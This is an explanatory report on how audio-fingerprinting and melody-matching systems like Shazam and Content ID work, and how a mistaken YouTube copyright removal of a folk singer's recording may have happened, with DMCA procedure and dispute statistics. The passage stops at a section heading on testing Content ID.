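Recognition software can find the same recording in two files, and some programs can find the same tune in two different performances. Neither kind of match shows who owns the recording or the tune. Media Nov advertises "AI-powered content recognition" without explaining how it works, but engineers at Shazam and Google have published detailed descriptions of such methods. A program using one could match a dance track that samples Shokin's voice to her own video.

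### Turning a recording into a fingerprint

An *audio fingerprint* is a compact numerical summary of a recording that software uses to recognise it. *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (Wang, 2003) explains the fingerprints behind Shazam, a service that identifies a song from a few seconds of sound picked up by a phone. Shazam's database then held more than 1.8 million tracks. The program fingerprints all of them in advance, then fingerprints each unknown excerpt in the same way.

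The program begins with a *spectrogram*, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. It keeps only the peaks, the points with more energy than everything around them. It chooses peaks that cover the recording fairly evenly and favours the strongest because they are the most likely to survive background noise and a poor phone connection. It then discards each peak's strength and keeps only its time and frequency, so turning up the bass or treble makes little difference. The result looks like a map of stars, and Wang calls it a constellation map.

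A single peak is a poor search term because many tracks have one at the same frequency. The program therefore pairs each peak with several others nearby. Each pair gives three numbers: the two frequencies and the time between them. These form a *hash*, a short code the program can look up in an index. If each number takes 10 bits, there are about a billion possible hashes, compared with 1,024 possible values for a single frequency. Making ten pairs from every peak takes about ten times the storage, but Wang estimates that it makes the search about 10,000 times faster.

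For each hash, the index records which track it came from and its position in that track. The hash does not include the position, so the software can match an excerpt from the middle of a song as well as one from the beginning.

### Testing whether the matches line up

Suppose a program compares a singer's video with a dance track that samples one phrase from it. The phrase begins 12 seconds into the video and 30 seconds into the track. The program finds four peaks in the phrase, at 440, 494, 523 and 440 hertz (vibrations per second), and pairs each peak with the next two, or as many as remain. This gives five hashes, all of which also occur in the track. One occurs again by chance in a synthesizer part.

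| Frequencies in the hash (hertz) | Gap between them (seconds) | Time in the video | Time in the track | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440, 494 | 0.4 | 12.0 | 30.0 | 18.0 |
| 440, 523 | 0.9 | 12.0 | 30.0 | 18.0 |
| 494, 523 | 0.5 | 12.4 | 30.4 | 18.0 |
| 494, 440 | 1.1 | 12.4 | 30.4 | 18.0 |
| 523, 440 | 0.6 | 12.9 | 30.9 | 18.0 |
| 494, 523 | 0.5 | 12.4 | 71.2 | 58.8 |

If the track contains the same recording, all the true matches have the same time difference between the two files, because the whole phrase has shifted by the same amount. Five of the six matches here differ by 18 seconds, and the sixth, in the synthesizer part, is a coincidence. The program counts the matches in the largest group with the same difference, which gives these two files a score of five.

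Whether five is enough depends on the threshold. Wang measures the scores that wrong tracks get and picks a threshold they would reach only, for example, 0.1% or 0.01% of the time. A stricter threshold also misses more real matches.

Real recordings produce far more hashes than this, and a small fraction of them can be enough for a match. Wang found that a heavily distorted 15-second excerpt could be identified with only 1–2% of its hashes intact, so drums and bass do not necessarily hide a voice. If 30% of the voice's peaks survived in a dance mix, roughly 9% of the pairs would, since both peaks in a pair have to survive. Shorter excerpts tolerate less noise. In Wang's tests with pub noise, the program recognised half of the 15-second excerpts when the noise was 9 decibels stronger than the music, and half of the five-second excerpts when it was 3 decibels stronger.

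Shazam occasionally received reports of false matches. According to Wang, these matches were often correct, because one track contained a sample of the other or was plagiarised from it.

*Music Identification with Weighted Finite-State Transducers* (2007), by Google engineers Weinstein and Moreno, describes a different method. It divides songs into short stretches of similar sound and sorts these into classes called "music phones", after the phonemes of speech. The program then looks for the song whose sequence of music phones contains the excerpt's sequence. It correctly identified 99.5% of ten-second excerpts from a collection of 15,455 songs, though these were clean recordings of songs already in the collection. Arnórsson and colleagues describe the method as similar to the technology behind Content ID, but YouTube may use something quite different today.

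Wang's program follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning. Weinstein and Moreno's program learns its music phones from the songs, and some newer systems use neural networks. A company could call any of these "AI", so Media Nov's use of the word does not show which kind it means.

### Altered samples

Producers often change a sample's pitch or speed to fit a new track. Raising the phrase in the example by two semitones, the distance from A to B, turns 440 hertz into 494 and 494 into 554. None of the hashes in the table would then match. Changing the speed alters the gaps between the peaks, which has much the same effect.

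*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) compares several current systems. Chromaprint and NMFP always found a 30-second track from an unaltered five-second excerpt. When the pitch went up by two semitones, Chromaprint succeeded in 1% of cases and NMFP in 6%. CLAP, which describes the general content of a sound, still succeeded in 91%, but did badly with background noise.

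Finding samples in finished music is a separate research problem. *Automatic Music Sample Identification with Multi-Track Contrastive Learning* (2025) explains that a program may have only a second or two of the old recording, surrounded by new instruments. Researchers had mostly trained such programs on artificial examples because they lacked enough real ones. *Training Music Sample Identification Models on Real Sample Pairs* (2026) instead uses pairs of commercially released tracks in which one samples the other, and reports accuracy scores 26% and 56% above the previous best on two standard tests. Such a program might find Shokin's voice in a track where ordinary fingerprinting would miss it.

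### Matching the tune instead of the recording

A recording's fingerprints do not normally match another singer's version. Wang reports that Shazam's program could identify the right performance among several by the same artist, even when people could hardly tell them apart. Matching a tune requires software that ignores most of what makes a performance distinctive, including its key, speed and instruments.

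The four frequencies in the example are the notes A, B, C and A. Another singer might start higher and sing D, E, F and D, at 587, 659, 698 and 587 hertz. None of the hashes would match, but both singers go up two semitones, up one and down three. A melody-matching program compares these steps.

*The Intervalgram*, by Walters, Ross and Lyon, describes a system they developed at Google for finding cover versions. Fifty times a second, the system measures which notes are sounding, ignoring the octave. It divides each octave into 32 steps instead of the usual 12 so that it can follow singers who drift out of tune. About four times a second, it summarises the surrounding 26 seconds of music relative to the most prominent note at that moment, so that recordings in different keys can still match. Each summary records notes close to that moment in fine detail and more distant ones more coarsely,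 to allow for differences in speed. The system then compares two recordings by looking for a long run of summaries that match in roughly the same order.

In a test on 80 pairs of recordings of the same songs, the system ranked the correct partner first for 43 (53.8%). Walters and colleagues accepted that the system would miss many covers in order to keep false matches very rare, because a large automatic system compares each song with a huge number of others. Shokin's recording lasts only 50 seconds, less than two full 26-second windows, so such a system would have relatively little to compare.

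Content ID appears to use both kinds of matching. Citing a patent by Google employees, Arnórsson and colleagues explain that the system first looks for a matching recording (Audio ID) and, if it finds none, compares the melody (Melody ID). One video can still receive claims of both kinds, because different rights holders may have supplied different files. A dance track containing Shokin's voice should produce a recording match with her video, while a choir's performance of "Bre Petrunko" should produce at most a melody match.

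The distinction is less reliable in practice. When Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded old classical pieces, Content ID sometimes made a recording claim based on someone else's performance of the same piece. A recording claim therefore does not prove that the upload and the claimant's file contain the same performance.

### Ownership comes from the claimant

Swapping the video and the track in the worked example would change the difference from 18 seconds to minus 18, but the score would still be five. The match shows that the two files share a phrase, but not whether the phrase in the track came from the video, the phrase in the video came from the track, or both came from an older recording. The date a file enters a database does not show this either, because a distributor may today add a recording from 1963 or a new track that samples a much older video.

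According to Arnórsson and colleagues, Content ID relies on rights holders to declare which rights they hold in which countries. Someone who claims a composition identifies a recording of it and declares ownership of the music. YouTube does not require the copyright's expiry date, so rights holders have to update the database themselves when a work enters the public domain. If they don't, or if they never had the rights, the system usually depends on an uploader to dispute the claim.

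A program could compare a song's title with a list of traditional songs, or a video's upload date with a company's founding date. These checks might have raised a warning about Shokin's video, but they would not have been conclusive.

### The exclusivity rule

Content ID compares uploads with recordings supplied by rights holders, called *reference files*. YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* requires a rights holder to have exclusive rights to the material in the file wherever it claims ownership. This rules out non-exclusively licensed material and public-domain recordings and compositions. YouTube also excludes production loops and sound-alike recordings because they are not distinctive enough.

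A match means little if the claimant does not hold exclusive rights to the matched audio. Two tracks may match only because both producers bought the same sample pack. The matched audio could also come from the singer who made the recording.

A producer who uses such a phrase may still have exclusive rights to the rest of his track. YouTube advises rights holders to exclude segments with third-party material, such as non-exclusive audio loops, from matching. This works if the voice appears only briefly, but if it continues over the beat for most of the track, the producer has to exclude most of the track, including the parts he made himself.

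TuneCore, another music distributor, is stricter with its clients. It does not accept tracks for Content ID if they contain samples or beats that other tracks have already used, even if the client has since obtained an exclusive licence. Clients also cannot submit tracks with samples from audio libraries.

YouTube requires a manual review before anyone claims a video that matches material sold or licensed at scale for use in other works. A sample pack fits that description, so if Shokin or Loopmasters put her voice into Content ID, someone would have to check whether each matching track came from a DJ who had a licence.

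Folk songs also do not meet the exclusivity rule, because nobody owns the tune. SoundCloud's *What is Digital Rights Management (DRM) and what content is eligible?* lists folk songs among material its users cannot claim through tools such as Content ID. That exclusion is too broad if it covers every new recording of a folk song, since each recording has its own rights.

Koutev's arrangement is harder to handle. It has an owner, but melody matching could easily flag a recording for sharing the melody, which apparently was not Koutev's. The system that Walters and colleagues developed also compares harmonies, but if Shokin sang a single line, any match would still come mainly from the melody.

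YouTube can disable reference files, withdraw access to Content ID or end its partnership with a company that misuses the system. Content ID's rules don't prevent a company from sending an ordinary removal request, because that requires no reference file. Media Nov could have found Shokin's video with its own software, or without any software, and would not have had to follow those rules.

### From a purchased sample to the singer's video

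A false match between a dance track and Shokin's video could happen without anyone lying. For example, a producer buys the "Folk Legends" pack, adds a beat to her voice and gives the finished track to a distributor. He describes it as his own music, which is true of the beat. The distributor assumes he owns everything in it and adds it to the catalogue of tracks its software is meant to protect.

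The software then compares the catalogue with videos on YouTube, including those uploaded before the track. Shokin's video contains the same phrase, and the matching hashes all have the same time difference, so the software reports that her video contains part of the producer's track. The sound does match, but the catalogue lists the producer as the owner. If an employee accepts the result without checking, or the software files removal requests automatically, the distributor asks YouTube to take down the recording that the producer sampled.

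The same catalogue track could also match dozens of other tracks that use Shokin's voice, so an automatic search for it should find those too, except where producers had altered the sample too much. Gault does not report any claims by Media Nov against the DJs, which counts slightly against the explanation. However, the DJs may have received unreported claims, or the company may have chosen only some of the matches.

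### How the claim against Shokin may have arisen

Media Nov never publicly named the work that supposedly matched Shokin's recording, and no source establishes how it found her video or whether AI was involved. The main possibilities are a catalogue track containing her voice, a melody match, a search for the song's title, a human mistake and a deliberate false claim. Some of these could have happened together, for example if an employee misunderstood a correct software match.

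Nobody has reported finding Shokin's voice in Media Nov's catalogue, and the company's email to her about Koutev does not mention a sample. But a track there with her voice would explain why a company whose known channels carry repetitive electronic music objected to a solo recording of a Bulgarian folk song. Many tracks with her voice exist, and the company advertises both recognition software and automated removal requests. A client could also have submitted Shokin's original recording as his own work.

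This is the easiest explanation to test. If the 500 channels averaged 300 three-minute videos each, they would contain 7,500 hours of audio. Wang's program could already search more than 1,000 times faster than real time in 2003, so it could check all of that audio for Shokin's voice in less than eight hours. Finding an unaltered sample would strongly support this explanation. Finding nothing would be less informative, because a producer might have changed the pitch or the company might distribute tracks that are not on its channels.

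A melody match fits better with the email about Koutev that TechSpot quotes. If Media Nov's catalogue includes a recording of his arrangement, software could have linked it to Shokin's performance. But it should also have matched other recordings of the song, including those by Koutev's own ensemble. The press reports mention no other removals, and there is no sign that Media Nov has melody-matching software.

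Content ID could have supplied the match, but it is unclear whether Media Nov has direct access to it. Arnórsson and colleagues report that 7,626 organisations have access, of which 4,454 actively used the system in 2025. YouTube does not publish their names. Smaller companies can use Content ID through an intermediary. If Content ID did supply the match, Media Nov would have had to send a removal request after seeing it instead of relying on an ordinary Content ID claim.

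A title search would be much simpler. Anyone could have typed "Bre Petrunko" into YouTube, found a video with about 125,000 views and reported it through the removal form. A client with another version of the song might have asked the company to look for copies, or software might have compared titles without analysing the sound. A title search could also explain why the company later defended its claim by referring to Koutev. It does not explain why the company chose Shokin's video from among the many versions with the same title, unless it reported others too. Different spellings may be part of the reason, since some catalogues use "Petrounko" and Bulgarian uploaders often write the title in Cyrillic.

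Media Nov may also have reported the wrong video. An employee could have pasted the wrong link or confused two recordings with the same title. The company initially promised to correct any error, and its statement that the video had received no views would make more sense if someone had been looking at another video. But a mistaken report seems less likely given the company's later messages, in which it continued to claim rights in the music and announced legal proceedings.

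The claim was deliberately false only if someone at Media Nov, or a client, knew that the company had no right to remove the video. Media Nov did not explain what rights it held, stayed silent, and quickly withdrew the claim after a journalist enquired. This behaviour is consistent with a deliberate false claim, but also with disorganisation and a wish to avoid bad publicity. The motive is also unclear, since no competing version that would have benefited from the removal has come to light.

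A sampled track best explains why an electronic music company would come across this particular recording, but a title search or melody match fits better with the company's later reference to Koutev. There is too little evidence to choose between these explanations. The text of the removal request could narrow the choice considerably, because US law requires a claimant to identify the work that the video allegedly infringes.

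## How YouTube handles removal requests and counter-notifications

According to YouTube's *Submit a copyright removal request*, the platform gives the uploader the claimant's description of the allegedly infringed work, and the uploader can also ask for a copy of the removal request. Shokin may therefore have had access to the request, which is the most useful document in the case, but the press accounts don't quote it.

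The procedure comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998 and which added section 512 to US copyright law (official text in govinfo's *Title 17*). Under section 512's *safe harbour*, a platform that stores users' uploads doesn't have to pay damages for its users' infringements if it meets certain conditions, including promptly removing material when it receives a proper notice. Platforms obey these notices to keep the safe harbour, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* points out that they never have to.

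### What the claimant has to state

Section 512(c)(3) requires a notice to contain, at least in substance:

- the signature of someone authorised to act for the owner of an exclusive right
- the copyrighted work, or a representative list if the notice covers several works
- the material to remove, with enough information to find it
- contact details for the claimant
- a statement that the claimant believes in good faith that the copyright owner, its agent or the law has not authorised the use
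- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the claimant is authorised to act for the owner.

The claimant swears under penalty of perjury only to having authority from the owner of the right, and makes the statements about accuracy and good faith without an oath. A distributor with a valid contract for a dance track could truthfully swear that it represented the producer, even if Shokin's video contained none of the producer's work. But if Media Nov based its request on Koutev's arrangement and had no authority from his successors, the sworn statement was false, though it would be perjury only if the signer knew that.

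The law does not require a contract, a recording or any other evidence of ownership. It is also fairly lenient about incomplete notices. If a notice identifies the work and the video and gives contact details but lacks a signature, for example, the platform has to contact the sender or otherwise help complete it. If the platform ignores the notice, a court may treat it as evidence that the platform knew about the infringement.

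YouTube accepts an email address as the claimant's only contact detail. It may share that address and the claimant's legal name with the uploader, but it keeps any telephone number and postal address confidential unless a lawsuit requires them. But if the uploader files a counter-notification, YouTube sends the claimant the whole document, including the uploader's home address.

### Which tool Media Nov could have used

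Any copyright owner can use the removal form in YouTube Studio, the site where uploaders manage their videos, or send the same information by email, fax or post. The claimant can ask for immediate removal or give the uploader seven days to delete the video and avoid a strike. The form also has an option to block future copies.

YouTube offers more powerful tools to people who need them often. The Copyright Match Tool uses the same matching technology as Content ID to find copies of a creator's videos, and lets the creator email the uploader, request removal or do nothing. YouTube said in its report for the second half of 2022 that the tool looked for copies of a creator's video only if the creator was the first to upload it. That should have favoured Shokin, because her video had been on the site for about three years when Media Nov was founded. But the tool also looks for copies of videos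 that a claimant has already had removed. If Media Nov had earlier taken down another video containing her voice, the tool could have flagged hers as a match.

The Enterprise Copyright Match Tool is for companies that remove videos regularly. YouTube's *Use the Enterprise Copyright Match Tool* describes a search page where a company can enter keywords, sort the results by number of views and select up to 100 videos at once. One signature covers the batch. The tool would suit a title search for "Bre Petrunko", but it is not known whether Media Nov has access to it.

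A company with access to Content ID can also turn a match into a removal request. The simplest explanation is that the request came through the removal form, because anyone can use it, but none of these routes can be ruled out.

### What YouTube checks before it removes a video

YouTube checks whether a removal request contains the information the law requires and appears valid. It may ask the claimant for a more precise title or evidence of authority to act for the owner. It may also ask whether the claimant has considered copyright exceptions, which YouTube says include the public domain. The video can stay up while YouTube waits for an answer.

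Some requests fail this review. In its report for the second half of 2023, YouTube describes common types of abuser, including people who impersonate a rights holder, creators who want to remove a competitor's video and "backdaters", who falsely claim to have made something first. But YouTube does not determine ownership. A reviewer may notice a suspicious email address when someone pretends to be a famous record label. An incorrect claim to an obscure folk recording is much harder to detect when it comes from a registered company, especially one that sincerely believes the recording belongs to a client.

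YouTube has not said whether it asked Media Nov for more information. If it did, Media Nov's answers should be in the copy of the request that the uploader can obtain.

### What a strike does

YouTube issues a strike and replaces the removed video with a notice naming the claimant. *YouTube Copyright Strike on a Live Stream* (2026), a guide from the streaming company LiveReacting, quotes YouTube's help pages as of 15 August 2026. YouTube can terminate a channel that receives three strikes within 90 days, and strikes no longer expire once a channel has three. Deleting a video after a strike does not remove the strike.

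The first strike does not seem to stop a channel from uploading ordinary videos. If the removed video was a live stream in progress, the uploader loses access to live streaming for seven days, or for 14 days after another strike.

YouTube gives members of its Partner Program, which shares advertising income with creators, seven extra days after a third strike before it terminates their channels. If a member files enough counter-notifications in that time to bring their strike count below three, and YouTube forwards them, it postpones the termination until the cases are settled. YouTube's decision on whether to forward a counter-notification can therefore affect a whole channel as well as a single video.

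Section 512 requires platforms to have a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". It does not specify three strikes or 90 days, or define a repeat infringer. YouTube counts removal requests it has accepted, even if no court has found that the uploader infringed. Shokin's single strike did not threaten her channel, but two more successful requests in the following weeks could have.

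### What the uploader has to state

Section 512(g)(3) requires the sworn statement, the name and address, and the acceptance of a US federal court's jurisdiction. The uploader must also sign the counter-notification, identify the removed material and where it appeared, give a telephone number, and agree to accept legal papers from the claimant.

The uploader swears to more than the claimant does. She must state under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake, but the claimant's statement about infringement is not under oath. Neither has to attach evidence.

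YouTube requires the uploader to explain "clearly and concisely" why the removal was a mistake or misidentification, an explanation that section 512(g)(3) does not require.

Under section 512(g)(2), a platform that receives a counter-notification meeting the legal requirements should promptly send the claimant a copy and say that it will restore the material in 10 business days. It should then restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notification, unless the claimant first tells the platform that it has filed a lawsuit to stop the infringement.

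The dates of Shokin's two filings are not public. If YouTube had received a valid counter-notification from her on Monday 19 October 2026, the 10 to 14 business days for restoring her video would have ended between 2 and 6 November. Without a lawsuit, the video would have been back more than a week before 404 Media published its article.

To keep the video down, the claimant has to ask for a court order against the infringement, not just damages. YouTube expects the court papers to name both the uploader and the video. If the uploader is based in the United States, YouTube also accepts a complaint to the Copyright Claims Board, a US tribunal for smaller copyright disputes. According to the Copyright Office, the board can award up to $30,000 in total and is meant to be cheaper than a federal lawsuit.

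### Where Shokin's case left this path

YouTube forwards a counter-notification only if it meets the legal requirements and clearly explains the uploader's right to use the content. It forwarded neither of Shokin's, so Media Nov never had to choose between suing her and letting the video return.

The published refusal concerned Shokin's explanation. Gault quotes YouTube as being unsure whether she had a "valid reason" for filing, whereas it would presumably have asked for an address or signature if one had been missing. This suggests that she failed the test YouTube had added, not one in the statute. The wording of the first refusal is not public, and it may have had a different cause.

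Under the statute, the period for restoring a video runs from the day the platform receives a counter-notification that meets the requirements of section 512(g)(3), whether or not YouTube has accepted it. If Shokin's documents met those requirements, the period arguably began even though YouTube never told Media Nov about them.

That would not have entitled her to get the video back automatically. Section 512(g) only makes restoration a condition of the platform's legal protection against claims by the uploader over the removal, although the Copyright Office writes that a platform "must" restore the material. If YouTube ignores a valid counter-notification, it can lose that protection. She would still need grounds to sue, such as a breach of contract, and platforms' terms usually give them wide freedom to remove videos.

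### The other route, for Content ID claims

An uploader who receives a Content ID claim can dispute it with the claimant, then appeal if the claimant rejects the dispute. If the claim blocks the video, eligible uploaders can skip the dispute and appeal immediately.

| | Removal request | Content ID claim |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the video | YouTube removes it and issues a strike | It usually stays up, but the claimant can block it; there is no strike |
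| Uploader's reply | Counter-notification | Dispute, then appeal |
| Who decides first | YouTube decides whether to forward it | The claimant |
| Claimant's deadline | 10 US business days after YouTube forwards the reply | 30 days for a dispute, 7 for an appeal |
| If the claimant does nothing | The video returns | The claim ends |
| Advertising income | Stops when the video disappears | YouTube holds it from the first day of the claim if the uploader disputes within 5 days, or from the date of a later dispute |

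If the uploader does nothing, any held income goes to the claimant after five days. After an appeal, the claimant can no longer reject the uploader's argument and must either release the claim or send a removal request, which can lead to a strike. The claimant can also schedule the removal for seven days later, giving the uploader time to cancel the appeal and keep the video online under the original claim.

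EFF, a US digital-rights group, argues that this last step discourages uploaders with good arguments. A musician may give up the income from one video rather than risk a strike, reveal her address and face a possible lawsuit. A claimant can also send a removal request at any earlier stage, so even a first dispute carries some risk.

Shokin's strike and counter-notifications point to a removal request rather than a Content ID claim. So does YouTube's own refusal of her replies, since the claimant would have decided a Content ID dispute. *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) describes a musician who received a typical Content ID notice. It told her that she was "now sharing revenues" with the copyright owners, and her video stayed up.

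If YouTube had forwarded Shokin's filings to Media Nov, the company's silence would have helped her under either procedure. An unanswered Content ID dispute succeeds after 30 days, and YouTube restores a video after ten business days if a counter-notification goes unanswered, so it would not have mattered that Media Nov's spam filter had caught the message. Because YouTube did not forward the filings, the video stayed down for as long as Media Nov ignored her emails.

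### Why it is safer for a platform to remove a video

A platform that loses its safe harbour can face large damages if a court holds it responsible for a user's infringement. A copyright owner can claim statutory damages without proving a financial loss. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* gives the usual range as $750 to $30,000 for each work. A court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

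If a platform sees a 1% chance that a video infringes, and leaving up an infringing video would cost $30,000 in damages, the expected cost of ignoring the notice is $300. At an assumed $2 per thousand views, a video with 125,000 views would have earned $250 in advertising over its whole life. A company that looked only at these figures would remove the video, even if it thought the notice was almost certainly wrong. Removing it would also save the cost of an investigation.

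Section 512(g)(1) protects YouTube from claims over removing a video in good faith, whether or not the video turns out to infringe. To keep that protection after acting on a claimant's notice, YouTube has to tell the uploader about the removal and follow the counter-notification procedure.

Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) argues that this imbalance encourages platforms to remove material before investigating the claim. It cites an investigation by the trade publication Press Gazette, which Google removed from its search results after an anonymous notice claimed that it copied an article in The Verge. Anyone who opened both articles could have seen that they were unrelated. But Techdirt writes that Google, which owns YouTube, rejects notices much more readily than most companies do.

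The safe harbour does not require a platform to accept an obviously false notice. If the video does not infringe, the platform is not liable for copyright infringement, with or without the safe harbour. YouTube could therefore have refused Media Nov's request without legal risk if it had known that Shokin was right. But it could not know that from the request, and to check, it would have had to compare her recording with an arrangement or a catalogue track that it may not have had.

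### Whether a platform can safely put a video back

Alfred Steiner, the copyright lawyer 404 Media interviewed, thought YouTube had little reason to side with the claimant once Shokin objected. According to Novaknown, he said many platforms restore material when an uploader says she has the rights, because "if they just put it back, they're at no risk."

Under section 512(g)(4), a platform that follows the counter-notification procedure does not become liable for copyright infringement by restoring the material named in the notice. YouTube is protected even if the restored video later turns out to infringe, because the claimant has had an opportunity to go to court.

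Section 512(g)(4) protects a platform that restores a video only if it has received a valid counter-notification. An email saying "I have the rights" does not qualify, because it lacks the required oath and the agreement to accept a lawsuit. The platform must also send the claimant a copy of the counter-notification and wait at least ten business days. If it restores the video sooner, or after learning that the claimant has sued for a court order, it loses this protection and risks liability if the video infringes.

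Steiner was speaking to a reporter and may have meant the formal procedure. If so, he is right about Shokin's case, as long as her counter-notifications were complete. YouTube could have forwarded them, waited the ten days and restored the video without risking damages. It did not need to decide who owned "Bre Petrunko" or find Shokin's explanation convincing.

If an uploader explains that she used a commercial recording without permission but credited the singer, she gives the platform strong evidence of infringement. The text of section 512(g)(4) seems to protect the platform even then, but its lawyers may not want to test that in court. Shokin made no such admission in her statements to the press.

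### Why YouTube screens counter-notifications

YouTube checks that counter-notifications are complete and clearly explain why the uploader has all the necessary rights. It gives "I gave credit to the copyright owner" as an example it would reject, since giving credit is not the same as having permission. It would forward a counter-notification from a creator who explained that she had made everything in the video, including the music. It also rejects filings without an address, which a claimant would need to sue.

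YouTube presents this screening as part of a balance between rights holders, creators and viewers. It says it cannot settle ownership because it is "not a court of law", but it can check whether the uploader has given the kind of reason that could justify restoring the video.

There is a reasonable case for some screening. Many people do not know what copyright permits. Someone who believes that crediting a singer makes a copy legal may swear to this in a counter-notification, give a large company her home address and be sued. Screening can also spare claimants from suing over counter-notifications that do not try to justify the use. The law gives them only ten business days to sue, which is little time to find a lawyer and prepare a case.

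The objection is that YouTube has replaced the statute's test with a stricter one. Congress required the uploader to swear to her belief and agree to face a lawsuit, and left the claimant to decide whether to sue. YouTube makes its own decision about the counter-notification before the claimant hears of it. An uploader can therefore meet every legal requirement and still fail because a reviewer, or possibly a program, rejects her explanation as unclear.

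For removals from the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded 21.4% of counter-notifications to claimants and rejected 75.8%. It also reports that fewer than 1% of counter-notifications led to a lawsuit. If that figure applies to the same group, fewer than 5% of the forwarded ones did. For most uploaders, YouTube's decision whether to forward the counter-notification therefore probably determines whether the video returns.

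EFF criticises YouTube for examining uploaders' filings more strictly than claimants' requests. In 2017, according to its figures, YouTube rejected or questioned removal requests for about 4% of the videos concerned, but rejected two-thirds of counter-notifications. Claimants therefore had a much easier time than uploaders, although most of the rejected counter-notifications may have been refused correctly, since uploaders may send many hopeless ones.

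Shokin had an unusually easy case to explain. A complete explanation would have said that she sang and recorded everything in the video, and that "Bre Petrunko" is a traditional song in the public domain, with no known author. If she gave only one of these facts, a reviewer might still have wondered who made the recording or whether she could use the song. If she had arranged the music herself, she could have added that too.

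It would be harsh to deny someone her own recording because she forgot one of those sentences. YouTube could ask the uploader for the missing point, as it asks claimants for more information before rejecting their requests. If her explanation still looked weak, YouTube could warn her that she might be sued and let her decide whether to send the counter-notification anyway.

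## How often copyright claims on YouTube are wrong

Nobody knows what share of copyright claims on YouTube are wrong. In 2025, about 0.35% of Content ID claims ended because an uploader disputed them. But when researchers uploaded old classical music that nobody should have been able to claim, Content ID claimed 45% of the videos. The first percentage is a share of claims and the second is a share of videos, and neither covers removal requests like the one against Shokin.

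### YouTube's figures for 2025

The latest edition of YouTube's copyright transparency report covers 2025. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, from June 2026, gives the main figures.

| | YouTube's figure | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 | |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 | 12.84 million ÷ 2,503 million = 0.51% |
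| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% | 0.6742 × 12.84 million = 8.66 million |
| Removals through the public form that led to a counter-notification | 9.9%, or just over 267,000 | 267,000 ÷ 0.099 = 2.7 million removals |
| Requests through the public form that YouTube judged likely to be false | More than 6% | 2.7 million ÷ 0.863 × 0.06 = about 188,000 |

The last row is an estimate, because the 6% is a share of all requests, including those YouTube refused. In late 2023, 86.3% of requests made through the form led to a removal. If that was still true in 2025, the 2.7 million removals came from about 3.1 million requests.

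The 8.66 million successful disputes are 0.35% of all Content ID claims. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the rights holder had to go to court to keep the video down, and fewer than 1% of those, or at most 106, led to a lawsuit.

Content ID accounts for 99.48% of copyright actions on YouTube. Only 4,454 rights holders used it in 2025, and they averaged about 562,000 claims each. The public form had 295,531 users, who averaged about nine removals each.

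### Why a dispute rate is not an error rate

Uploaders left about 2.49 billion claims undisputed in 2025. Most of these uploaders probably knew they had used someone else's music. Others may have had a good case but not disputed the claim, because their video stayed online and earned little anyway.

Dispute figures also leave out some creators who are afraid to object or feel unable to appeal, however bad the claim. *We Learn Through Mistakes* (Dergacheva and Katzenbach, 2023), an interview study of social media creators, found that fear of penalties and an inability to use appeals affected what they made. Most censored themselves, avoided certain material or changed their work before posting it.

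Uploaders who dispute a claim often give up when the claimant rejects the dispute. According to YouTube, claimants rejected 1,405,147 disputes in the second half of 2023, and uploaders appealed only 84,665 of those rejections, or 6%. Uploaders appealed another 94,343 claims directly, without disputing them first, and 54% of all appeals succeeded. Some of the uploaders who stopped after a rejection would presumably have won too, though those with strong arguments are more likely to continue. By 2025, 75% of uploaders who appealed after a rejection won.

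YouTube's figures are compatible with very different error rates, depending on what share of wrong claims uploaders overturned. Assuming every claim that ended after a dispute was wrong, 0.7% of Content ID claims in 2025 would have been wrong if uploaders overturned half of all wrong claims. The rate would have been 3.5% if they overturned a tenth, and 35% if they overturned a hundredth.

The outcome of a dispute doesn't prove whether the claim was right. The claimant decides whether to reject the dispute, and the uploader wins by default if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days, perhaps because the video isn't worth the trouble. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small 2023 study by Berkowitz in which 21 of 29 disputed claims expired and the rights holders released the other eight.

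The 6% figure for removal requests counts only requests that YouTube's reviewers caught and considered deliberate abuse, so it leaves out any false requests that succeeded. In late 2023 the reviewers rejected as invalid another 6.48% of requests made through the form, often because someone had misunderstood copyright or left out necessary information. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*, the abuse figure was 8.6% in the first half of 2021. The fall since then could mean that there are fewer false requests or that YouTube catches fewer of them.

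### The argument that few disputes mean few mistakes

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube's First Copyright Transparency Report 2021* (2022) takes the low dispute rate as a sign that Content ID makes few unjustified claims. In the figures it discusses, uploaders disputed 0.5% of claims and won about 60% of those disputes, so 0.3% of claims failed. It argues that the share of unjustified claims depends largely on who makes them. YouTube limits Content ID to organisations that need to manage rights on a large scale, understand copyright and have the resources to run a complex tool.

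There are good reasons to take this view. The typical claim probably concerns a well-known commercial song that the uploader knows belongs to someone else. Uploaders who lose advertising income also have a reason to object, and a first dispute is much less daunting than a counter-notification. If a large share of ordinary claims were plainly wrong, uploaders would probably dispute more than one in 200.

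EFF doubted YouTube's claim that it protects creators adequately. It pointed out that creators do not have the time or money to lobby YouTube, and cannot leave in protest because there is no comparable platform. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* takes a position between the two. It says that a tiny percentage of an enormous total can still be millions of cases, but that headlines about millions of false notices leave out how small a share of the total they are.

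The low dispute rate is decent evidence that most claims are uncontroversial. It is much weaker evidence about claims against people who record old music themselves, because they are a small fraction of uploaders. Content ID could put a wrong claim on every new recording of a Haydn quartet without noticeably changing a rate based on 2.5 billion claims.

A single bad reference file can also produce mistaken claims against thousands of videos while barely changing the overall percentage. YouTube describes a news channel that gave Content ID a reference file containing public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover. The file produced claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own.

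### Testing Content ID with known music

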